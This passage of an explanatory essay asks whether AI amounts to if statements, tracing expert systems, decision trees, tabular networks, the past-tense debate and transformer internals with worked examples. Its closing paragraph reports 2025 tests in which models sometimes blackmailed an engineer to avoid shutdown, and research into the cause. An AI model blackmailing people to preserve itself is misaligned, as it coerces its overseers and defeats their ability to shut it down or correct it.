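| 2 | cabinet, disk drive, controller | A and C | C | add a cable |

Rule C couldn't have run in the first cycle, because there was no controller yet. Rule A matched in both cycles and will run in the third, when no other rule matches.

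If a programmer wrote A, B and C as a chain of if-then-else statements, the computer would test A first, add the power supply and skip the other two on that pass. In the production system, the programmer could reorder the rules without changing the result, because the policy depends on the age of the facts and not on the rules' order in the file.

Some production systems are closer to an if-then-else chain than others. In the simplest kind, such as the eight-rule program for noughts and crosses, the interpreter goes down a fixed list and takes the first rule that matches. MYCIN, at the other extreme, generally tried every rule relevant to a question. As *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* explains, the doctors who supplied the rules therefore didn't have to worry about their order.

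The interpreter also contains no knowledge of the rules' subject. The Stanford team removed the medical rules from MYCIN and kept the rest as a tool called EMYCIN, which people then used to build other systems in medicine and engineering. A chain of if statements can't be reused this way, because the same code holds both the knowledge and the order in which it is applied. Davis and King note that either style can, in principle, compute anything the other can. The equivalence claim is therefore true here, but it leaves out how easily the builders could read and change the program, which was what mattered to them.

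This flexibility requires extra computation, because the interpreter must keep checking which rules match. With 1,000 rules of three conditions each and 500 facts, comparing every condition with every fact takes 1.5 million comparisons in each cycle, even though the previous action may have changed only two facts. In the 1970s Charles Forgy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, devised the Rete algorithm (*rete* is Latin for "net") to avoid this waste. It stores which facts satisfied which conditions, along with any partial matches, and tests only what has changed. Two changed facts then require at most 6,000 comparisons, plus some work to update the partial matches. When several rules share a condition, Rete tests it once for all of them. Rete uses more memory because it stores these results.

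### R1 and the cost of upkeep

The best-known commercial production system did a job much like the one in the example. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, sold its VAX machines as collections of parts, typically about 90 per machine, and orders often left out something essential. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon wrote R1, later called XCON, to complete the orders and draw diagrams showing how the parts fitted together. McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* that DEC had used the program regularly since January 1980.

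R1 was a success. A lecture page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, reports that DEC had already failed to do the job with a conventional program. By 1986 R1 had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy, and it saved the company an estimated $25 million a year. All four claims fit R1 well. People wrote the rules, the computer spent its time matching them, and if the program added a cable, it did so because of the rule that a certain drive needs that cable.

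R1 started with several hundred rules. Soloway (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reports that it grew to 6,200 over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly a dozen changes every working day. The program still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC created a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it. Wright (1993) also describes the effort of keeping the rules up to date and consistent as R1's most serious drawback.

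### Why the approach stalled

Many of the facts R1 needed were in DEC's product documents, but the builders of medical systems had to get theirs from people. The MYCIN team found it "totally useless" to ask doctors to tell them everything they knew, because the doctors weren't used to analyzing their own reasoning. Instead, the team discussed difficult patients with them, asked them to justify each question and decision, and picked out one rule at a time, which a programmer then usually translated into code. Some doctors said the process made their thinking clearer and more consistent, but it was slow. Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's creators, called the work "knowledge engineering". Other researchers hoped to avoid the interviews by having an algorithm produce rules from examples.

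Adding a rule could also have effects that its author didn't expect. Suppose two MYCIN rules each support *Streptococcus* with a factor of 0.1. Together they give 0.19, just under the threshold of 0.2, so the program ignores the organism. A third rule of the same strength raises the total to 0.271, and the program may now recommend treatment for it. Each rule may be reasonable, but nobody can tell what the third will do without knowing about the other two. The formula also assumes that each rule uses separate evidence. If two rules relied on different signs of the same problem, the program counted it twice, and the builders had to look for such overlaps themselves.

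Contrary evidence caused another problem. In an early version of MYCIN, eight or nine rules could raise the certainty of a conclusion to 0.999, and then a single rule against it, with a strength of 0.8, would lower it to 0.199. The program would drop a conclusion that nearly all the evidence supported. Van Melle changed the formula in about 1977, after which the same evidence gave a certainty of more than 0.99.

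A rule could contain a strategy for asking questions as well as medical knowledge. Its author might put one condition first to stop the program from asking a pointless question later, but nothing in the rule explained the order. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that builders should have recorded such strategies, and the medical reasons behind the rules, separately. Without those records, people found it hard to safely change rules they hadn't written.

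Expert systems failed badly outside the cases they covered. MYCIN had a list of 120 organisms and no information about the rest of medicine or everyday life. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat liked to say that a program for diagnosing skin diseases would diagnose a rusty car with measles. Human experts usually notice when they reach the limits of their specialty.

Many expert system projects never reached the point of regular use. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes its system as one of very few rule-based expert systems that had ever gone into operation. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed the same year, and by the early 1990s companies had lost much of their enthusiasm for expert systems.

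### Dreyfus and Cyc

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and later in *Mind over Machine* (1986) with his brother Stuart, that experts don't follow rules. A learner driver may change gear at a speed the instructor specifies, but with practice starts to listen to the engine as well, and eventually changes gear without thinking. On this view, an expert who has to state rules can only go back to the kind beginners use, so a program made of these rules will never be as good as the expert.

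Dreyfus also argued that people need judgement to know when a rule applies. If that judgement came from more rules, people would need judgement to apply those too, and so on without end. He concluded that at some point a person must simply see what matters in a situation.

The brothers tested this on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan had to add numbers he heard at about one a second while playing chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master, and he more than held his own. This suggests that strong players don't need to reason consciously through each move. In Turing's terms, Kaplan may not have been consulting rules of conduct, but laws of behaviour could still describe what his brain did and predict his moves.

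The experience of people who built expert systems partly supports Dreyfus. Feigenbaum described experts who looked at their own rules and said they were true, but not always, as anyone who had seen enough cases would know. He worried that knowledge might turn into "ten thousand special cases". MYCIN's test scores are evidence against Dreyfus, since its rules did as well as specialists. But the specialists, like MYCIN, were working from written summaries, so they had little chance to use their skill at noticing what matters in a patient.

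Lenat thought that expert systems failed because they lacked common sense, and that people could supply it. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down the everyday knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because everyone has it, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. If a program's specialised rules didn't cover a problem, it could use this general knowledge or find an analogy. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the project would take about 250,000 rules and 350 years of one person's work. He expected that once Cyc had enough knowledge, it would be able to learn most of the rest by reading.

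Dreyfus replied that common sense is mostly skill, which people can't write down as facts, and that adding facts would only make it harder for a program to find the relevant ones. To address the problem of relevance, Cyc's engineers divided its knowledge into many separate contexts, so that Dracula could be a vampire in one while vampires didn't exist in another. They also wrote specialised reasoning methods for common kinds of problem.

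When Lenat died in 2023, Cyc contained tens of millions of hand-written statements and had some paying customers, but it still could not learn most things by reading. Dreyfus was right that writing down common sense would be far harder than supporters of the approach expected. His broader doubts about computers have held up less well. Language models now answer many of the everyday questions that Lenat had in mind for Cyc. They learned to do so from text, without a hand-written list of facts or the human body that Dreyfus thought such understanding required.

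### Hand-written rules in 2025 and 2026

People still use hand-written rules for many narrow jobs. Manufacturers check orders for complicated products much as R1 did, for example with configuration tools from the business software company SAP. Hospital software warns doctors when a new prescription may interact with a drug the patient already takes. Snort and Suricata, which detect attacks on computer networks, compare traffic with thousands of rules that security analysts keep updating. Drools, a free rule engine for business decisions, uses a matching algorithm descended from Rete. Few people would now call all of these AI, although the EU's legal definition still covers some expert systems.

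Programmers who write tax software don't have to get the rules out of experts, because legislators publish them. In July 2025 the United States introduced a deduction of up to $25,000 a year for tips, which starts to shrink when a single person's income passes $150,000. Programmers had to add those conditions to their code before Americans filed their returns in 2026.

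## Rules learned from data and the dispute over networks, from the 1980s

Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, estimated that interviewing experts usually produced a few rules per person per day, while a complex task might need thousands. A program could instead learn the rules from examples labeled with the right answers. Some machine learning therefore does produce if-then-else statements, often far more than anyone could write by hand.

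Quinlan developed his program ID3 in response to a challenge from Donald Michie, who had helped to build the matchbox player for noughts and crosses. Michie wanted a program that could classify chess endings with a king and rook against a king and knight, using patterns on the board to determine whether the side with the knight would lose within a fixed number of moves. ID3 learned to do this by building a decision tree.

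### How a program grows a decision tree

ID3 starts with all the examples in one group and looks for the test that best separates the answers. It measures how mixed a group is by its entropy. With two possible answers, this is 0 bits if every example has the same answer and 1 bit if the answers are equally common. If a fraction p of a group of emails is spam, then:

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

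Suppose there are eight emails and four are spam, so the entropy is 1 bit. The word "prize" appears in three of the spam emails and one of the other four. Splitting on "prize" gives two groups of four, one with three spam emails and the other with one. Each group has an entropy of 0.811 bits, so the split reduces the entropy by 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. The program makes the same calculation for every other word.

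| Word | Emails with it | Emails without it | Average entropy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" | 3 spam, 1 other | 1 spam, 3 other | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| "school" | 0 spam, 1 other | 4 spam, 3 other | 0.862 | 0.138 |
| "loan" | 1 spam, 0 other | 3 spam, 4 other | 0.862 | 0.138 |
| "today" | 2 spam, 2 other | 2 spam, 2 other | 1 | 0 |

"Prize" has the largest gain, so it becomes the first test. ID3 then repeats the process inside each group. Suppose the genuine email about a prize is the one that mentions a school, and the spam email without "prize" is the one that offers a loan. Each of these words separates its group completely, and the tree is finished:

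```
if the email contains "prize":
    if it contains "school": not spam
    otherwise: spam
otherwise:
    if it contains "loan": spam
    otherwise: not spam
```

The finished tree is the kind of program the joke describes, so the execution claim is true of it, but the authorship claim is false because nobody wrote its rules. People labelled the emails, decided that the tests would be about words, and wrote ID3. ID3 then calculated which three words to test and in what order.

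CART, which the statistician Leo Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984, grows trees in much the same way. It usually measures how mixed a group is by the chance that two random draws from it have different labels, which is 1 − p² − (1 − p)². Splitting on "prize" lowers this from 0.5 to 0.375, while splitting on "today" leaves it at 0.5. CART can also test a number against a threshold, such as whether an email contains more than three links. To predict a quantity, such as the price of a house, it averages the values of the examples that end up in the same group.

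A tree can classify every training example correctly and still be useless on new ones. If each of the eight emails had a different subject line, splitting on the subject would put every email in its own group and gain a full bit of information, but it would not help classify a ninth email with a new subject line. Quinlan describes a similar medical case in which the program chose the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, over features that specialists thought more relevant. One remedy is to allow only tests with two outcomes, as CART does.

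Mistakes in the examples also cause trouble. In Quinlan's main illustration, which classifies 14 Saturday mornings by their weather, one wrong label increases the smallest correct tree from 8 nodes to 12. Quinlan therefore made the program reject any test of a feature unless there was very high confidence, for example 99%, that the feature was related to the answer. CART instead grows a large tree and then removes branches that improve accuracy too little to justify their size.

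With these precautions, trees can correctly classify cases that weren't used to build them. In one of Quinlan's chess tasks, 1.4 million positions reduced to 715 distinct descriptions, and a tree that classified all of them correctly needed about 150 nodes. Trees built from a random fifth of the descriptions classified over 84% of the rest correctly. Always giving the more common answer would have been right about 65% of the time.

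The explanation claim is true of a small tree, since the program blocked an email because of the tests it passed or failed. But the tree is even less help than MYCIN in explaining why a rule is there. A doctor could at least have justified MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, while "school" is in the spam tree only because of one email.

### Hundreds of trees at once

A single tree is unstable because changing a few training examples can change the first test and therefore everything below it. Breiman's random forest (2001) reduces this instability by growing hundreds of trees and combining their votes. The program grows each tree from a random sample of the examples and considers only a random selection of features at each split. The trees then tend to make different mistakes, and the vote cancels out many of them.

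Gradient boosting grows its trees one after another, each predicting the error left by the earlier ones. Suppose a house is worth $340,000 and the program starts from the average price, $300,000. The first tree predicts the gap of $40,000, but the program adds only a tenth of that, to limit the damage if the tree is wrong. The next tree predicts the remaining $36,000. If every tree predicted its gap perfectly, the error after 50 trees would be about $206. Popular versions include XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

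A boosted model might have 500 trees, each up to six tests deep. Together they have up to 32,000 paths, each equivalent to an if-then rule. To make a prediction, the computer runs at most 3,000 tests and adds up 500 numbers. So the execution claim still holds, and the authorship claim fails as it did for the single tree. The explanation claim is much weaker than before, because 500 rules apply to every case and each changes the answer only a little.

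For years boosted trees were usually the best choice for tabular data (rows and columns, such as a bank's loan records), even after neural networks took over work with images and text, but this is no longer true. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 methods on 51 datasets, chosen from 1,053, and found that recent neural networks did as well as boosted trees or better. On small datasets, these included networks of the same type as TabPFN, which its developers train in advance on a great many artificial tables. A user gives TabPFN some labelled rows along with the rows to predict. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) notes that models in this group need no further training on the new table.

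Networks have since widened their lead. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a version of the network that does extra computation before answering beats every model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points on TabArena's datasets, even when those models are tuned and combined. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 76% of head-to-head comparisons.

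Tree models still do better on some tables. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) scored models by how reliably they rank a positive case above a negative one, with 1 as a perfect score. On one dataset, XGBoost scored 1.000 and the better of two versions of an earlier TabPFN scored 0.976. On a breast cancer dataset, the TabPFN model scored 0.886 and XGBoost scored 0.773. Calling the best tools for tabular data a pile of if statements was accurate until quite recently, but is now mostly out of date.

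### A network that learned the past tense

Neural networks raise a harder problem for the explanation claim, because a network can behave as if it followed a rule that nobody can find in it. In the 1980s researchers argued about this using the English past tense. Children who hear the invented verb "rick" will often say that someone "ricked" yesterday. They can't have memorised "ricked", so it seems they must know a rule for adding -ed. Many children also say "came" at first, then "comed", and later "came" again, as if a newly learned rule had temporarily overridden their memory.

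In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland argued in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* that neither fact requires a rule in the child's head. They compared language to a honeycomb. A rule can describe its regular shape, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing against each other, not from a rule stored in the wax. In Turing's terms, adding -ed might be a law of behaviour rather than a rule of conduct.

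Their network had 460 input units and 460 output units, with a connection from every input to every output, which makes 211,600 adjustable weights. Each unit stood for a feature of three neighbouring sounds, such as a vowel between two consonants of a certain type. The present tense of a verb switched some of the inputs on. Each output unit then added up the weights from those inputs and compared the total with its own threshold:

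probability of switching on = 1 / (1 + e^(−(total − threshold)/T))

T determines how random the result is. During training, the program compared the outputs with the correct past tense. If a unit was off when it should have been on, the program added 1 to each weight from an active input and lowered the unit's threshold by 1. If a unit was wrongly on, the program did the reverse. This procedure contains conditionals, but none of them mentions -ed or irregular verbs.

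A toy version with eight inputs and eight outputs shows how the same weights can hold both a rule and an exception. Every input pattern combined one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The network had to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 became 2-5-7. The one exception was 1-4-7, which had to stay the same. After training on only 2-5-8 and 1-4-7, the network got each output unit right about 90% of the time. Rumelhart and McClelland then trained it on all 18 possible patterns. After ten rounds it was applying the rule to the exception too, an error like saying "comed" for "came". After 500 rounds it nearly always got everything right, including the exception.

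The full network went through the same stages. It was trained on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten rounds, and then on 420 verbs for another 190 rounds. When the new verbs were added, its performance on the common irregular ones dropped, and for about 20 rounds forms like "comed" were stronger than the correct ones. By the end, it made almost no mistakes on the 420 verbs.

Rumelhart and McClelland then tested it on 86 rarer verbs it had not been trained on. For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, it produced only the correct past tense. For another 12 it produced the correct form alongside a wrong one, for six it produced only wrong forms, and for the remaining six it gave no clear answer. For the irregular verb "weep", it produced both "weeped" and "wept". A few errors were stranger, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail".

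### Pinker and Prince's objections

Two years later Pinker and Prince published *On Language and Connectionism*, a long critique with eight objections. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) explains that some concerned the way the network represented words. The network recorded which groups of three sounds a word contained, but not how often or in what order they occurred. In the Australian language Oykangand, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight". Both words contain the same groups, so the network represented them identically. "Slit" and "silt" have no group in common, although they are made of the same four sounds.

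Pinker and Prince also thought the network performed poorly. They estimated that it ranked the correct form first for only about 67% of verbs, and it produced blends such as "ated", which children rarely do. They doubted even its "comed" stage, because Rumelhart and McClelland had switched abruptly from a list with 20% regular verbs to one with 80%, whereas the proportion that children hear stays about the same while they are learning.

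Pinker and Prince's most important point for the explanation claim was that failing to see rules in a network is weak evidence that it has none. Nobody can point to rules in the circuit diagram of a computer that proves theorems, yet the computer may be following them. A network could be the machinery that carries out a rule, or it could make the rule unnecessary. Rumelhart and McClelland believed it made the rule unnecessary. Pinker and Prince thought that people form the past tense of regular verbs by rule and look up irregular forms in memory.

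McClelland and Patterson write in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* that, if the rule account is right, a rule should appear suddenly in a child's speech and apply to every verb regardless of its sound or meaning, and brain damage should be able to destroy it separately from memory. The network account predicts the opposite on all three points. After 25 years of debate, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear which side had won, although the main ideas of the network account had by then spread through the study of language.

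Kirov and Cotterell repeated the experiment with a type of network designed for machine translation. It reads the sounds one at a time, which solves the problem with *algal*. They used 4,039 verbs, kept a tenth of them for the final test, and didn't start with a list of irregular ones. For comparison, they ran a program that learns explicit rules from the same verbs.

| | Unseen regular verbs | Unseen irregular verbs | All unseen verbs |
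|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 98.9% | 28.6% | 95.1% |
| Rule learner | 100% | 0% | 94.5% |

A low score on unseen irregular verbs isn't a failing, since a person who had never heard "threw" would probably say "throwed" too. The network made that mistake but produced no blends like "ated". It also got "slung" right, apparently by analogy with verbs like "cling". Most of the practical objections therefore applied to the 1986 design and not to neural networks in general.

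But good answers don't show that the network works the way people do. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained the same kind of network many times and compared its answers on invented verbs with people's. The match varied between runs, and the combined results fit people's answers less well than an older rule-based model did. Neither study settled whether the network had learned a rule. Kirov and Cotterell deliberately avoided the question, arguing that anything that picks up systematic patterns could count as following rules.

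### Rule or analogy in a language model

Regular verbs can't show whether a model is following a rule or drawing an analogy with known verbs, because both give "ricked". Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, looked for a case in which the two would give different results. English turns adjectives into nouns with -ity or -ness. Adjectives in -able mostly take -ity (availability) and those in -ish take -ness (selfishness), but those in -ive and -ous can take either.

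The researchers invented 50 adjectives for each of these four endings and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns appeared in the training text of GPT-J, a language model released in 2021. They then measured which noun GPT-J considered more probable, using 12 different prompts. They also fitted two much simpler models to the real adjectives and nouns in the same text. One works out rules and applies the most reliable rule that fits the new word. The other stores all the known words and chooses the noun ending whose words most resemble the new one. Each model had two versions, one counting every word once and the other counting every occurrence. The table gives the agreement between GPT-J and the better version of each model.

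| Ending of the adjective | Rule model | Analogy model |
|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 70.3% |

One of the invented adjectives was "pepulative". The most reliable rule turns it into "pepulativity". But "pepulative" closely resembles "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" appears 1,544 times in the training text, while "manipulativity" appears 26 times. The analogy model that counted every occurrence therefore chose "pepulativeness", and so did GPT-J.

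These results favour analogy only modestly. The difference for -ive is not statistically significant, and with two options, random guessing would match GPT-J's choice about half the time. Even the better model fails to predict roughly 30% of the choices for -ive and -ous.

A further test used real words. If GPT-J formed "selfishness" by rule, its confidence in the noun shouldn't depend on how often the noun had appeared in training. But GPT-J was more confident about nouns that had occurred over 100 times than about those that had occurred ten times or fewer, for all ten endings in this test and with every prompt. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that it used no rule for any of these endings. This is good evidence that GPT-J stores individual words, but a model that had learned a rule and also memorised common words might show the same effect. Ruling that out would require looking inside the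 model.

People seem to choose differently from GPT-J. When 22 English speakers chose nouns for the same invented adjectives, the analogy model that counted each word once matched their choices best, at 76% for adjectives ending in -ive and 64% for those ending in -ous. GPT-J matched 63% and 50%. The newer and larger GPT-4 matched only 44% and 40%, which Hofmann and colleagues attribute to its relying even more on how often each word appeared in its training data.

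Other tests with invented words also suggest that the number of examples matters a lot. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2026) tested six language models and found that they did better in languages with more speakers, which usually have more text to learn from. The number of speakers mattered more than how complicated the grammar was. This fits the idea that the models rely on analogy, although a program that learns rules also needs examples.

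## What a neural network runs and where its behaviour comes from, from 2012

For years after the past-tense debate, most researchers working on practical problems preferred other methods to neural networks. Around 2012 a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by the network pioneer Yann LeCun and colleagues because a trained network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The same year, a neural network won the ImageNet challenge, an annual picture-recognition contest. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of new pictures for which the right label wasn't among the program's five best guesses.

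Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the winning network, now known as AlexNet. According to *Deep Image* (2015), its top-5 error was 16.42% when trained only on the supplied pictures. The next two teams had errors of 26.17% and 26.98%, so AlexNet led by almost ten percentage points. The often-quoted 15.3% is for a version that also used extra pictures. By 2014 the best entry had an error of 6.66%, close to the 5.1% that researchers measured for a human.

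Earlier programs for recognising objects also learned from examples, but usually from features that people had designed, such as how many edges ran in each direction in a small patch of the picture. Training only settled how much each feature counted, as in Samuel's checkers program. AlexNet started from the picture's colour values and learned the features too. Its lower layers picked out simple features such as edges, and higher layers combined them into shapes. *Optimal Approach for Image Recognition using Deep Convolutional Architecture* (2019) lists this as one of the main reasons for the improvement. AlexNet also needed fast graphics chips and a great many labelled pictures. Its victory led much of the field to stop designing features by hand.

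### One unit, worked by hand

AlexNet had 60 million parameters and 650,000 units. Each unit multiplied its inputs by weights, added up the results and one more number called the bias, and applied a simple nonlinear function. AlexNet mostly used ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Suppose a unit has inputs of 2 and 0.5, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.1:

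total = 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6

output = max(0, 0.6) = 0.6

If the right answer for this example is 1, the squared error is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates how fast the error would change if each parameter increased slightly, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error. When the total is positive, the rate of change for each weight is 2 × (output − target) × input. The bias works like a weight on an input that is always 1. With a step size of 0.1, the program subtracts 0.1 times its rate from each parameter.

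| Parameter | Before | Rate of change of the error | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.5 | 2 × (−0.4) × 2 = −1.6 | 0.66 |
| Second weight | −1 | 2 × (−0.4) × 0.5 = −0.4 | −0.96 |
| Bias | 0.1 | 2 × (−0.4) × 1 = −0.8 | 0.18 |

The same inputs now give 1.32 − 0.48 + 0.18 = 1.02. This is slightly too high, and a second step brings the output to 0.999.

A person chose the target, the measure of error and the step size, but not the new numbers 0.66, −0.96 and 0.18, which followed by arithmetic. In a real network, the starting weights are usually random too. Different examples would change the parameters in different ways, so training ends in a compromise between them. A weight in an early layer affects the error only through the units after it, so the program works backwards from the error, multiplying the rates of change along the way, a method called backpropagation.

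### How a language model produces a word

Almost all language models are transformers, a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. *microgpt* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a complete example in about 200 lines of Python. It trains a transformer on 32,033 first names and then makes up new ones. The transformer has 4,192 parameters, which all start out random. One run produced names including "kamon", "vialan", "ann" and "anna".

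To produce "anna", the program runs the network five times, once for each letter and once to end the name. Suppose it has reached "ann":

1. The program represents text as tokens, which are numbered pieces. In *microgpt* each letter is a token, so "a" is 0 and "n" is 13. Number 26 marks the start or end of a name. The text so far is therefore 26, 0, 13, 13.
2. It looks up the latest token in a table of embeddings, which has 16 learned numbers for each token. It adds another 16 learned numbers that represent the token's position.
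3. The next stage, attention, brings in information from earlier in the name. The program multiplies the 16 numbers by three sets of weights, which gives three new lists called the query, the key and the value. It has kept the keys and values of the earlier tokens. It compares the query with each key by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and then takes an average of the values in which the best matches count most. It does this in four separate groups of four numbers.
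4. The numbers then go through a feed-forward layer. This has 64 units like the one in the worked example, though without a bias, and another set of weights reduces their outputs to 16 numbers again.
5. A final set of weights turns these into 27 scores, one for each token that could come next.
6. The program converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random.

(After both the attention stage and the feed-forward layer, the program adds the new numbers to those it had before.)

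The conversion in the last step uses a formula called softmax. For a token with score s:

probability = e^(s/T) ÷ (the sum of e^(score/T) over all tokens)

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. If only three tokens were possible, with scores of 2 for "a", 1 for the end marker and 0 for "i", their probabilities at a temperature of 1 would be 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At 0.5, which *microgpt* uses, they would be 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%.

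The names "ann" and "anna" came from the same run. After "ann", the text and parameters were identical both times, so the probabilities were too. The random draw gave the end marker once and "a" the other time.

Training adjusts the parameters to make the correct next letter more probable. At the start, each of the 27 tokens has a probability of about 1 in 27, or 3.7%. Karpathy reports that after 1,000 steps, the average error is equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 9.3%. The figure is still low, but nobody could predict most letters of an unknown name with much confidence.

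ChatGPT runs the same loop on a much larger network. Its tokens are common words and pieces of rarer ones, and models of this kind have a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. The user's question and the reply form a single sequence, which the network extends one token at a time. Developers first train such a model on ordinary text, then on example conversations, and then on its own responses after people or programs have scored them.

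### Counting the conditionals

The word "if" occurs six times in the code of Karpathy's *microgpt* file.

| What the conditional tests | When it runs |
|---|---|
| Is the file of names missing? | Once, at the start |
| Is this line of the file non-blank? | While loading the names |
| Is the other number in this addition already in the program's own format? | At every addition of network values |
| Is the other number in this multiplication already in that format? | At every multiplication of network values |
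| Is this step of the calculation new to the backward pass? | During training |
| Is the new token the end marker? | After each token the program draws |

None of these is a rule about names, such as an instruction to put "u" after "q". Karpathy mentions this as the kind of pattern that the probabilities come to reflect, and adds that the model "doesn't learn explicit rules". The code shows that nobody wrote such rules, but Pinker and Prince's warning about the past-tense network applies here too, and researchers would have to examine the trained parameters to find out whether they encode any.

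The execution claim has some literal support here, because the two format checks run constantly. Karpathy wraps each number in extra information so that the program can calculate gradients, so it has to check whether a number is already wrapped. But the result of each check depends on its place in the code, never on which name the program is producing. Larger systems process numbers in big blocks, so they don't need to check each one. The program's loops also have to test whether they have finished, but these tests don't involve names either.

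The rest is mostly arithmetic. For each new token, the network multiplies by 3,504 weights, and attention requires further multiplications. Changing one number in the file would give the network a second layer, with 3,072 more parameters but no new if statements.

Current models have far more parameters. In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which it described as the world's largest open-weight system (one whose parameters anyone can download), according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 670 million times as many as *microgpt*. The software that runs such a model has more than six conditionals, since it must divide the work between many chips and serve many users at once. But engineers would need most of that code whatever the model had learned.

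The equivalence claim still holds for *microgpt*. Someone could write a rule for every possible beginning of a name, such as "if the name so far is 'ann', use these 27 probabilities". The program produces at most 16 letters, so this would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ rules. These rules would replace 4,192 parameters and be much harder to read.

### ReLU, routing and stopping

ReLU can fairly be described as a conditional, which someone could use to defend the objection. If the total is positive, the unit passes it on, and otherwise it outputs zero. But the same function can be written without a condition, as (x + |x|)/2, and a chip can calculate it without jumping to a different instruction, so whether it counts as a conditional is partly a matter of definition. Even if it does, *microgpt* has 64 of them for each token, compared with at least 3,504 multiplications. Training also sets the weights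 that determine when each unit switches on, so ReLU does not support the authorship claim.

Treating ReLU as a conditional is more useful for the equivalence claim, because it allows mathematicians to divide a network's possible inputs into regions with one linear formula each. But this doesn't apply directly to every current model. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) gives the function that Kimi K3 uses in its feed-forward layers:

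φ(g, u) = [4 tanh(g/4) · σ(g)] × [25 tanh(u/25)]

Here g and u are two weighted sums of the same inputs, σ(g) is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. If u is 1, the output is −0.26 when g is −1, 0 when g is 0, and 0.72 when g is 1. The output changes smoothly as g changes, with no threshold at which the formula switches.

The way Kimi K3 selects which parameters to use is a better candidate for a real conditional. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that a mixture-of-experts model replaces the ordinary feed-forward layer with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 896 experts in such a layer, of which 16 process each token, plus two shared experts that process every token, so only 104 billion parameters, under 4% of the total, are active for each token.

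This resembles a rule such as "if the token looks like this, use these experts", but the condition comes from training. A part of the network called the router multiplies the 7,168 numbers that represent the token by learned weights, which gives each expert a score between 0 and 1. The program adds a correction to each score and picks the experts with the highest totals.

For example, suppose there are four experts and the program must pick two. Their scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and the third has a correction of 0.2 while the others have none. The totals are 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, so the first and third experts process the token. The program then uses the original scores to set how much each expert counts. The first gets 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, and the third gets 36%.

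People did write the procedure that sets the corrections, but its purpose is to spread the work evenly among the experts. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes the usual approach, which repeatedly adjusts each correction by a fixed amount to send more tokens to underused experts. Kimi K3 sets the corrections more directly. Nobody has to decide that one expert should handle chemistry and another French. The program therefore does choose between different calculations when it routes tokens, but the authorship claim is mostly false.

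The program ends a name when the network produces the end marker. The test for that marker is an ordinary conditional that a person wrote, and it affects every name. But apart from the limit of 16 letters, Karpathy didn't write a rule about how long names should be. Training determines how likely the network is to produce the marker after "ann" or "an".

### What the developers do decide

Another reply is that people still determined the behaviour, because they wrote the training code, selected the data and defined the objective. These decisions do affect the behaviour. *microgpt* can't produce a capital letter because its data contains none. Its objective rewards plausible names, whether or not anybody has them, so "karia" is a good answer. Karpathy compares this to a chatbot confidently stating something false.

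But the same code can produce very different behaviour. Karpathy says that if someone replaces the names with a list of cities or short poems, the model will learn to generate those without any other change to the code. In the comments under Karpathy's file, one reader links to a version that writes stories in emoji and another to one that composes guitar melodies.

In a sense, the code and data together determine everything the program produces. Karpathy even set the starting point of the random number generator, so someone who repeats the run with the same software should get the same parameters and the same names. But as with the census in the debate about Lovelace, the people who order the procedure don't know the result in advance. With language models, the result may even be something the developers specifically didn't want.

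In 2025 tests with fictional dilemmas, models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. If a person had written a rule that caused this, Anthropic could have found and deleted it. Instead, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, had to run experiments to find out where the behaviour came from.

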